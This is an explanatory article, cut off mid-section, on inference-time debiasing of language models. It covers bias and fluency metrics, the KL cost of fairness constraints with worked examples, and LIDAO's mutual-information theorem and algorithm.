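# Bias and fluency trade-offs when language models are debiased during generation

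## What is inference-time debiasing, and how are bias and fluency scored?

Inference-time debiasing techniques aim to reduce a language model's measured bias by changing how the trained model generates text, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Bias here means, roughly, that a model portrays some demographic groups more negatively than others, or serves them worse. Many of the early examples came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave it the opening "The man worked as", and it continued with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart". It continued "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya".

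A method that removes a biased pattern from generated text usually changes other things about the text too. Whether those changes look like a drawback depends on what researchers measure. They have measured gaps between groups, averages over all groups, fluency, distance from the original model, and at least one score that combines bias and language ability.

### How a model writes, and where one can intervene

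A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, write the step as follows, with c for the text so far, f(c) for the vector into which the network encodes it, and e(w) for the vector that stands for token w:

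p(w | c) = exp(e(w) · f(c)) / Σᵥ exp(e(v) · f(c))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A token is more probable when its vector aligns more closely with the context vector.

A decoding rule then uses the probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and finally takes the most probable one. Two other common rules draw tokens at random. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all the texts the model could produce for a prompt make up its output distribution.

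Debiasing methods can intervene in the data, in training or during generation, and *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the early work this way. Data methods change what the model learns from, for instance by adding copies of training sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. Training methods change the training objective or edit the model's weights afterwards. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce text that a second model, trained on people's preferences, rates highly. Data and training methods overlap, since new data has no effect until a model trains on it. Generation methods leave the model unchanged and alter what happens between the prompt and the finished text.

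That last option is appealing largely for practical reasons. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically takes several days on several graphics processors, even for a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. People who can reach a commercial model only through its interface cannot change its weights. Anyone who discovers a new bias after training would have to train the model again.

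Generation-time methods fall into four families:

- Some methods alter word probabilities just before the model picks a token; DExperts, for example, compares a model of toxic text with a model of non-toxic text and shifts the probabilities towards the second.
- Activation steering adds or removes a direction in the model's internal activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, while the model runs.
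- Instructions go in front of the prompt, like the "Treat all genders equally" that Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, used.
- Best-of-n selection generates n drafts and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest.

Papers classify debiasing methods differently, which makes them harder to compare. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) separates prompting from its "inference-based" class. *DeFrame* (2026) groups changes to internal representations with changes to parameters. *COFT* (2026) separates methods by whether they leave the model's weights frozen. This is probably the most useful distinction for measuring what debiasing makes worse, because switching off a frozen-weight method restores the original model. Some methods are still borderline. For example, *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive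 Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) re-optimises a small set of the network's parameters during decoding.

### Local bias and global bias

Most bias measures use paired prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "He worked as a" and "She worked as a". Liang and colleagues distinguish local bias from global bias. Local bias is a difference in next-token probabilities at a given step, such as a higher probability of "doctor" after the first prompt than after the second. Global bias is a difference in some property of the finished texts. In their example, a model describes the man as known for "being strong and assertive" and the woman for "being quiet and shy". A reader or classifier can score these phrases differently even if no single word is much more probable for one sex than for the other.

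A standard way to measure local bias is total variation distance. For two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no token in common. Suppose a model has only three candidates for the next word. After "The man worked as a" it gives "doctor" 0.5, "nurse" 0.1 and "teacher" 0.4; after "The woman worked as a" it gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.3. This means that 30% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

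Yang and colleagues add up each token's differences over all the prompt pairs before taking the absolute value. The order matters because differences in opposite directions cancel. If "doctor" leans towards men by 0.3 on one pair and towards women by 0.3 on another, its total over those two pairs is zero.

For global bias the usual measure is a mean gap. Let g be a classifier that scores a text, a₁ to aₙ the texts about one group, and b₁ to bₙ the texts about the other:

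gap = |(1/n) Σᵢ g(aᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ g(bᵢ)|

If a classifier marks 30 of 100 texts about women as negative and 20 of 100 texts about men, the gap is 0.10. For a yes-or-no property like this one, the total variation distance is the same. Liang and colleagues average the absolute differences within pairs of texts. The result is at least as large as the mean gap and often much larger, because chance variation in either direction adds to it. Even two texts sampled from the same prompt would show some "bias" on this measure.

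Not every strong association is a bias. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", the word "doctor" is likely partly because of "man" and partly because of "surgery". Only the association with "man" is a problem. A method that also breaks the association with "surgery" produces a worse language model, so Liang and colleagues also check that the word that really follows in a natural text keeps a high probability after either version of the prompt.

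### Sentiment, regard and toxicity

The classifier g can be almost anything. Three kinds dominate.

Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording of a text is overall. The usual tool for scoring it is VADER, which needs no training data. It looks words up in a dictionary of positive and negative ratings, combines the ratings, and applies rules for context to give a score between −1 and 1. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) counts a text as positive if it scores 0.5 or higher and negative if it scores −0.5 or lower. It also replaces people's names with "Person" before scoring so that the names themselves don't affect the result.

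Regard is how well or badly a text presents the person or group it is about. Sheng and colleagues introduced it because a text's sentiment can differ from how it presents its subject. In one of their examples, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", XYZ stands for a member of some group. The sentiment is positive because the friend is happy, but the regard for XYZ is negative. Conversely, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for XYZ.

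Three annotators labelled each of 360 machine-written texts to create data for a regard classifier, with the demographic group masked as XYZ so that it would not sway them. The 302 texts with a clearly positive, neutral or negative majority label were kept. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was fine-tuned on 212 of these and then labelled close to 80% of the 30 test texts correctly. This is a small dataset for a classifier that has been used for so long. BOLD used the classifier for only two genders and two racial groups because the training data covered little else. Regard tests are still in use, and *Debias It Yourself* includes one in its evaluation of Qwen3.5-27B, a far newer model.

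How well sentiment approximates regard depends on the subject of the text. Human labels for sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 for texts about how people regard someone ("XYZ was known for") and at 0.70 for texts about occupations, which tend to be worded neutrally even when the job is stigmatized. VADER's sentiment scores correlated with the human regard labels at only 0.69 for the first group and 0.54 for the second.

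Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that could drive people from a discussion. The definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) describe the version of that time as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and they counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and measured the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. They also measured the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of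 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective API score of 0.7 as a 70% probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text, so a score has no stable meaning outside that collection. Their argument seems stronger. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, which makes results from different papers harder to compare. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%, and a published toxicity ranking of 37 models changed order.

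According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to recompute older toxicity scores that relied on it. As an alternative, Dhamala and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on a public set of toxic comments and counted a text as toxic if it triggered any of six labels, such as insult or threat. Their scores and Perspective's use different scales, so one should check which classifier produced each figure before comparing toxicity across papers.

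### Fluency and distance from the original

Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a scoring model, and people commonly read lower values as more fluent. It comes from the average log-probability of the tokens. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how unsure the scoring model is, on average, about each token in a text. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a debiasing method forces an odd word with probability 0.001 into the last position, the perplexity rises to 20. Because a single bad token can have this effect in a short text, perplexity is sensitive to broken sentences. However, a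 low value does not show that the text still has the content it would have had without the intervention.

KL divergence compares whole distributions. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. For the three-job example above, with p the probabilities after "man" and q those after "woman", it is 0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 + 0, or about 0.32 nats. Swapping p and q gives about 0.37 nats, so a paper has to state which distribution comes first.

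Liang and colleagues use KL divergence to measure both local bias and the effect of debiasing on the model's output. For local bias, they compare a model's distributions for two paired prompts. For the effect of debiasing, they compare the debiased and original models' distributions for the same prompt. Ideally both divergences are small, but reducing local bias requires some departure from the original model. If the original produces different distributions for paired "he" and "she" prompts, the debiased model has to change at least one of them to bring them closer together.

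### StereoSet's three scores

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests bias and language ability together, using 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion written by crowdworkers in the United States. Each item has a context and three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the completions are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The model generates no text and is scored only on which completions it assigns higher probability.

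The language modeling score, or lms, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible completion to the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. The stereotype score, or ss, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. Its ideal is 50. ICAT combines the two:

ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A perfect model gets an ICAT of 100, a model that always picks the stereotype gets 0, and a model that guesses at random gets 50. The smallest GPT-2 had an lms of 83.6 and an ss of 56.4 on the test set. The calculation uses the smaller of ss and 100 − ss, here 43.6, so its ICAT is 83.6 × 43.6/50 = 72.9. (The published figure is 73.0, presumably because the rounding came later in the calculation.) The large GPT-2 was the better language model, with an lms of 88.3, but it got a lower ICAT of 70.5 because its ss was 60.1.

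A combined score hides trade-offs between bias and fluency. If a method brought the small GPT-2 to a perfect ss of 50 but cut its lms to 75, its ICAT would rise to 75, even though the model would choose meaningless continuations over meaningful ones nearly nine percentage points more often. An ss of 50 can also mislead, because a model that is strongly stereotyped on half the items and strongly anti-stereotyped on the other half would also score 50. Chand and colleagues applied the same three scores to ten more recent models and report lms and ss as well as ICAT.

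Since StereoSet reads probabilities, best-of-n selection among finished drafts cannot move its scores at all. Testing that family takes generated text.

### Three sets of prompts

In BOLD, by Dhamala and colleagues, a model continues 23,679 sentence beginnings taken from English Wikipedia, which are about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. RealToxicityPrompts, by Gehman and colleagues, contains about 100,000 half-sentences from web text, chosen to cover the range from harmless to toxic. BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues (2021), contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups, and "unknown" is always one of the answers.

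BBQ has a score of its own. Half of its contexts are ambiguous: a girl and a boy stay behind after a math class, and the question is who is bad at math. The right answer is "unknown". The other half supply the missing fact. Leaving the "unknown" answers aside, the basic score is

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score s runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no lean. For ambiguous contexts, the score is s multiplied by the share of wrong answers, on the reasoning that biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and names a person in the other 40, 30 times in line with the stereotype. Then s is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the ambiguous score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

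A method that merely makes the model say "unknown" more often will lower this number, so it should be read alongside accuracy on the informative contexts, where "unknown" is wrong. Parrish and colleagues also warn that a score near zero does not prove a model unbiased, especially outside the English-speaking United States, for which they wrote the questions. Later teams responded by writing versions for other countries. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) covers Bangladesh and cites Korean work in which a machine-translated BBQ and a properly adapted one gave different measurements of bias.

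### Level and group gap

All of these scores can answer two different questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. The level is the average of a score over all groups. The group gap is the difference between groups. Suppose that a method for reducing toxicity has the following effect on the average toxicity of a model's texts:

| | Texts about group A | Texts about group B | Level | Group gap |
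|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Texts about both groups are less toxic than before, and the overall level of toxicity has fallen by more than half. But the gap between the groups has doubled. Texts about group B used to be a third more toxic than texts about group A, and are now five times as toxic. This is an improvement for someone who wants the model to produce less abuse, but a new problem for someone who wants it to treat the groups equally.

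Yang and colleagues compared several real methods on GPT-2 and found that DExperts reduced toxicity the most, while the bias between groups grew. This is close to a case of one score improving in level while its gap widens, but not an exact one, because they measured toxicity with Perspective and bias with regard. The gap can also narrow while the level worsens. In the 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues found that just replacing top-k with nucleus sampling made generated texts less biased on regard but more negative.

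## Why does changing the output distribution have a cost?

A debiasing method can rarely remove the bias from a model's output distribution and leave the rest unchanged, because probabilities have to add up to one. If some texts become less likely, others must become more likely, and the two sets of texts usually differ in more than their bias. It is possible to calculate the smallest change to the distribution that satisfies a given fairness condition, and every method that satisfies the condition must change the distribution by at least that much.

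### The smallest sufficient change

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat this as a constrained problem. Let p₀ be the original output distribution, p the debiased one, and φ(x) a number that describes text x, such as 1 if it is about a woman and 0 if it is not. The task is to

minimise KL(p ‖ p₀) subject to Σₓ p(x) φ(x) = m

where m is the average one wants, for instance 0.5. If m is 1, every single text has to have the property. Otherwise the condition applies only to the output as a whole, and individual texts can go either way. The solution is

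p(x) = p₀(x) exp(λ φ(x)) / Z

Here λ is the number that makes the average of φ equal m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of φ multiplies a text's original probability by another factor of exp(λ), so two texts with the same φ keep their relative odds.

To see why nothing cheaper works, take any other distribution r that meets the condition. The logarithm of p(x)/p₀(x) is λφ(x) − ln Z, so its average depends only on the average of φ, which is m under both r and p. It follows that

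KL(r ‖ p₀) = KL(r ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ p₀)

and since no KL divergence is negative, r costs at least as much as p.

An outright ban is the simplest case. The solution deletes the forbidden texts and scales up the rest, which amounts to conditioning the original model on producing an acceptable text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that the cost is −ln Z, where Z is now the share of the original output that passes. So a ban that half the texts survive costs 0.69 nats, and one that a tenth survive costs 2.30. Rejection sampling, which draws texts until one passes, produces exactly this distribution and needs 1/Z drafts on average. (Best-of-n selection has a different cost, which rises with n.)

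Kim and colleagues also explain that this target is desirable because it preserves the model's knowledge among the texts that are still allowed. Suppose a model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If the ban allows both sentences, the ratio is still 100 afterward.

Meeting the condition can still require a large change to the distribution when the original model is far from satisfying it. Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Raising that to 50% means multiplying the probability of every biography of a woman by 6.8 and that of every other text by 0.54, which gives a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the original model. This ideal distribution is easier to specify than to sample from, so they trained a model to imitate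 it, and about 36% of that model's biographies were about women.

Other researchers instead fix how far the output distribution may move and reduce bias within that limit. *DSO* (2025), an activation steering method, rewards the model for balancing stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers while capping the KL divergence from the original model. Neither approach settles how many nats of divergence to accept for a given reduction in bias. *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization* (2023) likewise acknowledges that it is unclear how much language modeling ability one should give up for a given gain in fairness.

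### What a nat does to fluency

The KL divergence between two output distributions is the sum, over all positions, of the average divergence between their next-token probabilities, so small changes add up over a text. A method that changes the next-token probabilities by an average of 0.02 nats at each position changes the distribution over 50-token texts by 1 nat.

Its relation to perplexity is less direct. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which presents a debiasing method for decoding, gives the average increase in how surprising the texts are to the original model as

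KL(p ‖ p₀) + H(p) − H(p₀)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The last two terms can hide the first. Suppose a model writes 100 different texts equally often and a debiasing method makes it write just one of them. The KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but the entropy falls by the same amount, so the average surprise doesn't change at all. Perplexity under the original model would show nothing wrong.

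Khalifa and colleagues compared several training methods for making GPT-2 very positive. One method produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 of its samples. The sentence is positive and fluent, so measuring perplexity would not show that the model had lost everything else it could write, but measuring KL divergence from the original GPT-2 would.

### Example 1: one ban, or one shared rate

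Suppose 20% of a model's texts about group A and 40% of its texts about group B are negative. Banning negative text closes this gap. If the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, the new distribution's KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 nats for group A and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 nats for group B.

Moving both groups to 30% also closes the gap, and costs far less:

- Group A: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.03 nats
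- Group B: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.02 nats

The average cost is about a fifteenth of what it was under the ban. But the method makes negative texts about group A one and a half times as likely as before, purely so that the two groups match.

This isn't an accident of the numbers. The cost of a small move grows roughly with the square of its size, so two short moves are cheaper than one long one. Whenever the objective counts only the divergence and the gap, the optimum will therefore make things somewhat worse for the group that was better off. (The cheapest shared rate here, weighting the groups equally, is 29%.)

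Changing only the texts about group B rules this out. Bringing them down to 20% shifts group B's distribution by 0.09 nats and leaves group A's unchanged, which is still a much smaller change than the ban requires. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) study this option for classifier data in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. They look for the nearest distribution, in KL divergence, on which the best classifier is exactly fair, and they treat changing only the disadvantaged group as an easier special case. An earlier language-model experiment with a similar aim, in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), started from a model whose texts about Muslims had an average regard score of 0.385 and set the target at 0.568, the score for Christians.

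The fairness condition therefore needs to specify the overall rate of negativity as well as require no gap between the groups. The ban lowers that rate to zero, which takes a large change to the output distribution. If the groups are equally common, giving both a rate of 30% leaves the overall rate at 30%, while changing only group B lowers it to 20%.

### Example 2: losing the group, or straining the text

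In the first example, the group was fixed in advance. Often the group depends on what the model generates, so a debiasing method can also change which group the text is about.

Suppose a model first mentions group A or group B, with probability 0.5 each, and then adds a continuation. The continuation is biased 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Half of all texts are therefore biased, and the aim is to have none.

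Conditioning exactly on unbiased text keeps the 5% of texts that are about A and unbiased and the 45% that are about B and unbiased, then rescales them to 10% and 90%. The KL divergence from the original distribution is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats. Masking biased words at the second step, by setting their probability to zero, leaves the first step unchanged, so A stays at 50% and the divergence is 0.5 × ln 10 + 0.5 × ln(1/0.9) = 1.20 nats.

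| | Original | Exact conditioning | Masking at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention A | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Biased texts | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Unbiased texts about A become more likely by a factor of | – | 2 | 10 |
| Unbiased texts about B become more likely by a factor of | – | 2 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.69 nats | 1.20 nats |

Exact conditioning and masking both eliminate biased text. Exact conditioning does so largely by making the model stop writing about group A. With masking, the model still writes about group A, but it is forced into continuations it would otherwise have chosen only one time in ten. In a real model, such continuations are more likely to be awkward or off-topic.

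Which is better depends on what one wants to preserve. Erasing the group is the smaller change as measured by KL divergence. If each group must also keep its 50%, the smallest change in this example is masking, which has a KL divergence 0.51 nats higher than erasing the group.

Equal shares don't guarantee equal quality, though. Masking moves the texts about A by 2.30 nats and those about B by 0.11. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) proves more generally that a model can give every group exactly the right share of its output and still reproduce one group much less faithfully than the others. In the paper's study of biographies written by Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, the quality and variety of the texts differed by gender even after rejection sampling had matched the shares of men and women to those in Wikipedia.

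### Why masking and conditioning come apart

Both methods forbid the same texts, so it may seem odd that they disagree. The difference is that exact conditioning looks ahead. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out, it has to weight each candidate token by the probability that the text will eventually turn out acceptable:

p(next token | text so far) ∝ p₀(next token | text so far) × P(acceptable ending | text so far, next token)

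In Example 2 the second factor is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which pushes the model away from A before anything biased has appeared. Kim and colleagues give a more natural case. Exact conditioning avoids the word "malaria" by making the model less likely to write that mosquitoes raise the risk of something. Masking lets the model write that phrase and then blocks "malaria", the obvious next word.

Masking can greatly distort the output distribution even in tiny cases. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five zeros and ones, all 32 equally likely, and a grammar allows 17 of them. Exact conditioning gives each permitted string its correct probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. It is the only permitted string that starts with a zero, so once the model has written that first zero, which it does half the time, the mask forces the other four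 digits to be zeros. By the measure used here, masking changes the model's distribution by 1.39 nats and exact conditioning changes it by 0.63.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule for how masking changes the output distribution. At each step, the mask removes some tokens, and the decoder scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. These scaling factors multiply over a whole text. The factor is largest for texts that passed through steps where the mask removed nearly all the probability, which are the texts the model was least likely to write.

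Researchers on structured output, such as computer code or database queries, regard this as a defect and try to fix it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) uses a simpler statistical model to estimate how likely each prefix is to lead to text that meets the constraint, then generates many partial texts in parallel and reweights them. This is clearly an improvement for database queries, but less clearly one for debiasing, because a better approximation to exact conditioning would also come closer to removing group A from the text.

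Such repairs also have a limit. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some bans, no efficient model that writes token by token can match exact conditioning unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. Practical methods have to approximate or use extra compute to generate repeated drafts.

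### Constant constraints are more than fairness needs

Both examples so far banned a kind of text entirely, which is a stronger condition than equal treatment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAO*, call such conditions constant constraints because they force one property to a single value everywhere. Their two examples from earlier work are steering a model to write positive text about everyone and removing gender information from what it writes. They argue that much of the lost fluency comes from constraining the text more than equal treatment requires.

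Liu and colleagues define bias as the mutual information between two properties of a finished text, its global property g (say, whether it is negative) and the demographic group a that it mentions:

I(g; a) = Σ p(g, a) ln [ p(g, a) / (p(g) p(a)) ]

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one property by knowing the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and with two groups it can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the groups are equally common, it is 0.024 nats in Example 1 and 0.37 nats in Example 2.

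Holding g or a constant makes I(g; a) zero and so removes the bias, but it isn't necessary. In Example 1, moving both groups to 30% also brings the mutual information to zero, and it changes the output distribution much less than a ban does. In Example 2, it is enough for half the continuations about each group to be biased. With mentions held at 50% each, this changes the distribution by 0.51 nats, compared with 1.20 for masking.

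In that last case, half the texts are still biased in the ordinary sense, and the model now writes them about B as often as about A. The definition misses this because mutual information measures the gap between groups and ignores the overall level of bias. It also ignores erasure, since a model that never mentions group A gets a perfect score. Some other objectives share this weakness. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a penalty on the difference between the log-probabilities of paired words such as "man" and "woman". Two equally rare words satisfy that penalty as well as two equally common ones.

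Still, penalising only the association is now used beyond running text. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) aims to make protected attributes in tables generated by language models independent of several features at once, such as income and education, using mutual information.

### LIDAO's theorem and its proof

Since nobody can compute I(g; a) directly while a text is still being written, Liu and colleagues look for a condition on single tokens. They define two quantities at each step t, where c is the text so far and X the next token:

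ℓ(g; t) = I(g; X | c) and ℓ(a; t) = I(a; X | c)

The theorem involves two quantities, which are how much the next token reveals about the group and how much it reveals about the property of the finished text, beyond what the text so far has revealed. It states that if at least one of the two is zero at every step, then I(g; a) = 0. Each token may therefore give new information about the group or about whether the text will be negative, but not both. A constant constraint would remove one of these kinds of information from every token.

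LIDAO gives a sample in which the language model Falcon continued a prompt with "the black male and did nothing". By LIDAO's estimates, "black male" should not depend on g, and "nothing" should not depend on a.

The proof needs two facts about mutual information. Learning X as well as a can't reduce what one knows about g, so I(g; a | c) ≤ I(g; a, X | c). And the right-hand side splits into what X reveals and what a then adds. Together they give

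I(g; a | c) ≤ I(g; X | c) + I(g; a | c, X)

The association that remains before a token is at most the information the token gives about g plus the association that remains after the token. Mutual information is symmetric, so this bound also holds with I(a; X | c) in place of I(g; X | c).

Now start at the end and work backwards. The complete text determines both g and a, which leaves nothing uncertain, so the association that remains after the last token is zero. At the last token, one of the two ℓ terms is zero by assumption. Choose the version of the inequality that contains it, and the association before that token is also zero. Repeat this for the token before, and so on, until no text is left. What remains is I(g; a) itself, which must be zero. (Liu and colleagues state the condition only for steps after the first, but the proof needs it at the first step too, since a single opening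 word can reveal both the group and the property.)

The same argument gives something useful when the condition holds only approximately:

I(g; a) ≤ Σₜ min( ℓ(g; t), ℓ(a; t) )

The bias is at most the sum of the smaller terms.

LIDAO's condition is sufficient but, like a constant constraint, stricter than necessary. For example, a model might write a single word, choosing "hero", "heroine", "villain" and "villainess" equally often. Gender and negativity are independent, so there is no bias. Yet the word reveals both, and each ℓ is 0.69 nats, so a method that followed the theorem would intervene on an unbiased model. The condition therefore allows solutions that lose less fluency than those allowed by constant constraints, but it doesn't identify the one that loses the least.

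### How the algorithm works

LIDAO builds on the method of Yang and colleagues, which tries to reduce both ℓ terms at every step. LIDAO concentrates on whichever is easier. For each new token it does the following:

1. It estimates ℓ(g; t) with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and ℓ(a; t) by comparing word vectors with those of listed group words such as gendered nouns and pronouns.
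2. It combines the estimates into one loss. One variant takes the smaller, after dividing each by a running average of its own recent values, because otherwise the estimate on the smaller scale would win every time. The other variant multiplies the two, which puts more pressure on the smaller one.
3. It takes one gradient step on a small set of the model's parameters, the bias terms in the top 18 layers. ("Bias" here is a technical name for constants that a layer adds.)
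4. It mixes the new next-token probabilities with the original ones by multiplying powers of the two, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1 for GPT-2 and of 0.8 and 0.2 for the larger models.
5. It samples a token and restores the parameters.

Like the method it builds on, LIDAO is therefore a borderline case of inference-time debiasing.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The theorem uses the true ℓ terms, but the algorithm has only estimates of them. ℓ(g; t) depends on the finished text, so at the third token it depends on how the model will write all the later ones, including any further interventions. Exact conditioning is hard for the same reason. The estimates use only the text so far and the next token. The group estimate also relies on a word list, so it can miss a subject's gender when a sentence makes it obvious without using a listed word.

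Small errors then accumulate. Liu and colleagues tested continuations of up to 20 tokens. If each step leaves 0.01 nats in the smaller term, the bound allows a total of 0.2 nats, eight times the bias in Example 1. The real bias may be much lower, but the theorem no longer rules out a total of 0.2 nats. One gradient step and a partial mixture are also unlikely to bring either term to zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LIDAO reduces bias without eliminating it, and they suspect the inexact estimates are the cause. In their tests on GPT-2 and two models with seven billion weights, a few gaps widened.

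Prompts that name the group cause a different problem. After "The woman worked as", the group is already known, so later tokens add no information about it. This makes ℓ(a; t) zero at every step, and the theorem's condition holds without any intervention. The bias appears only when the model's continuations are compared with those after "The man worked as", and the condition does not include that comparison. Most of the standard tests use such pairs of prompts.

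Liu and colleagues give a bound for this case. Let a be, as before, the group that the generated text mentions, and let a′ be the group one would identify from the prompt and the text together. Then

I(g; a′) ≤ I(g; a) + H(a′ | a)

The last term is the uncertainty about the group that remains after reading only the generated text. If there are two equally common groups and the text never mentions the group, that uncertainty is ln 2. Mutual information between the group and anything else can't exceed ln 2 in this case, so the bound adds no constraint.

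eLIDAO addresses this by making the generated text name the group. It instructs a copy of the same model to mention the group as often as possible, then takes the probabilities of group words from that copy. This shrinks the last term and gives LIDAO mentions of the group to work on. But it also changes the output distribution, because the model repeats "woman" or "she" where the original model would not have.

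## How do methods that alter next-word probabilities damage fluency?

Exact conditioning requires the probability that each unfinished text will end acceptably, which usually takes too much computation to calculate. Practical methods instead use a signal that is easier to compute, such as a second model's scores for possible next words. Six such methods appeared between 2019 and 2021, tested mostly on GPT-2, and later papers often use them for comparison. They differ in where they intervene, and therefore in what goes wrong.

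### A prefix that changes the subject

The simplest intervention leaves the model's calculations alone and changes what it reads. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, search for a trigger, a string of tokens that goes in front of every prompt. Let F(Y; t, d) be the total log-probability that the model gives to a set of sample texts Y after trigger t and a prompt about group d. The search looks for the trigger that maximises

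Σ_d [ F(neutral; t, d) + F(positive; t, d) − F(negative; t, d) ]

where the sum runs over both groups. It starts from "the the the the the the" and keeps swapping tokens until no swap improves the total. *ROBBIE* (2023), which uses the same technique, explains that the gradient at the model's input layer shows which swaps to make. A search takes one to two hours on one graphics card.

The trigger doesn't make sense, because nothing in the objective requires it to. The one for Black and white people contains "Leica" and "natureconservancy" among fragments of Japanese. Annotators still rated the grammar of the output 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.9 without a trigger. But the subject drifted, and words about photography and nature became common in the texts about both groups.

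The same thing happens in the chatbot DialoGPT. Asked what Shanice was known for, it answered "Fighting people?" without a trigger, but said she was a professor at MIT when given a trigger that began with "MIT". The average regard score rose from 0.30 to 0.53 for Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for white names, nearly closing the gap. Perplexity would not detect the change of subject. The objective is also a constant constraint, because it rewards neutral or positive text about everyone.

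### Comparing two predictions

Self-Debias, GeDi and DExperts all estimate what the next-word probabilities would be if the text were toxic or biased, and shift the model's probabilities away from those estimates.

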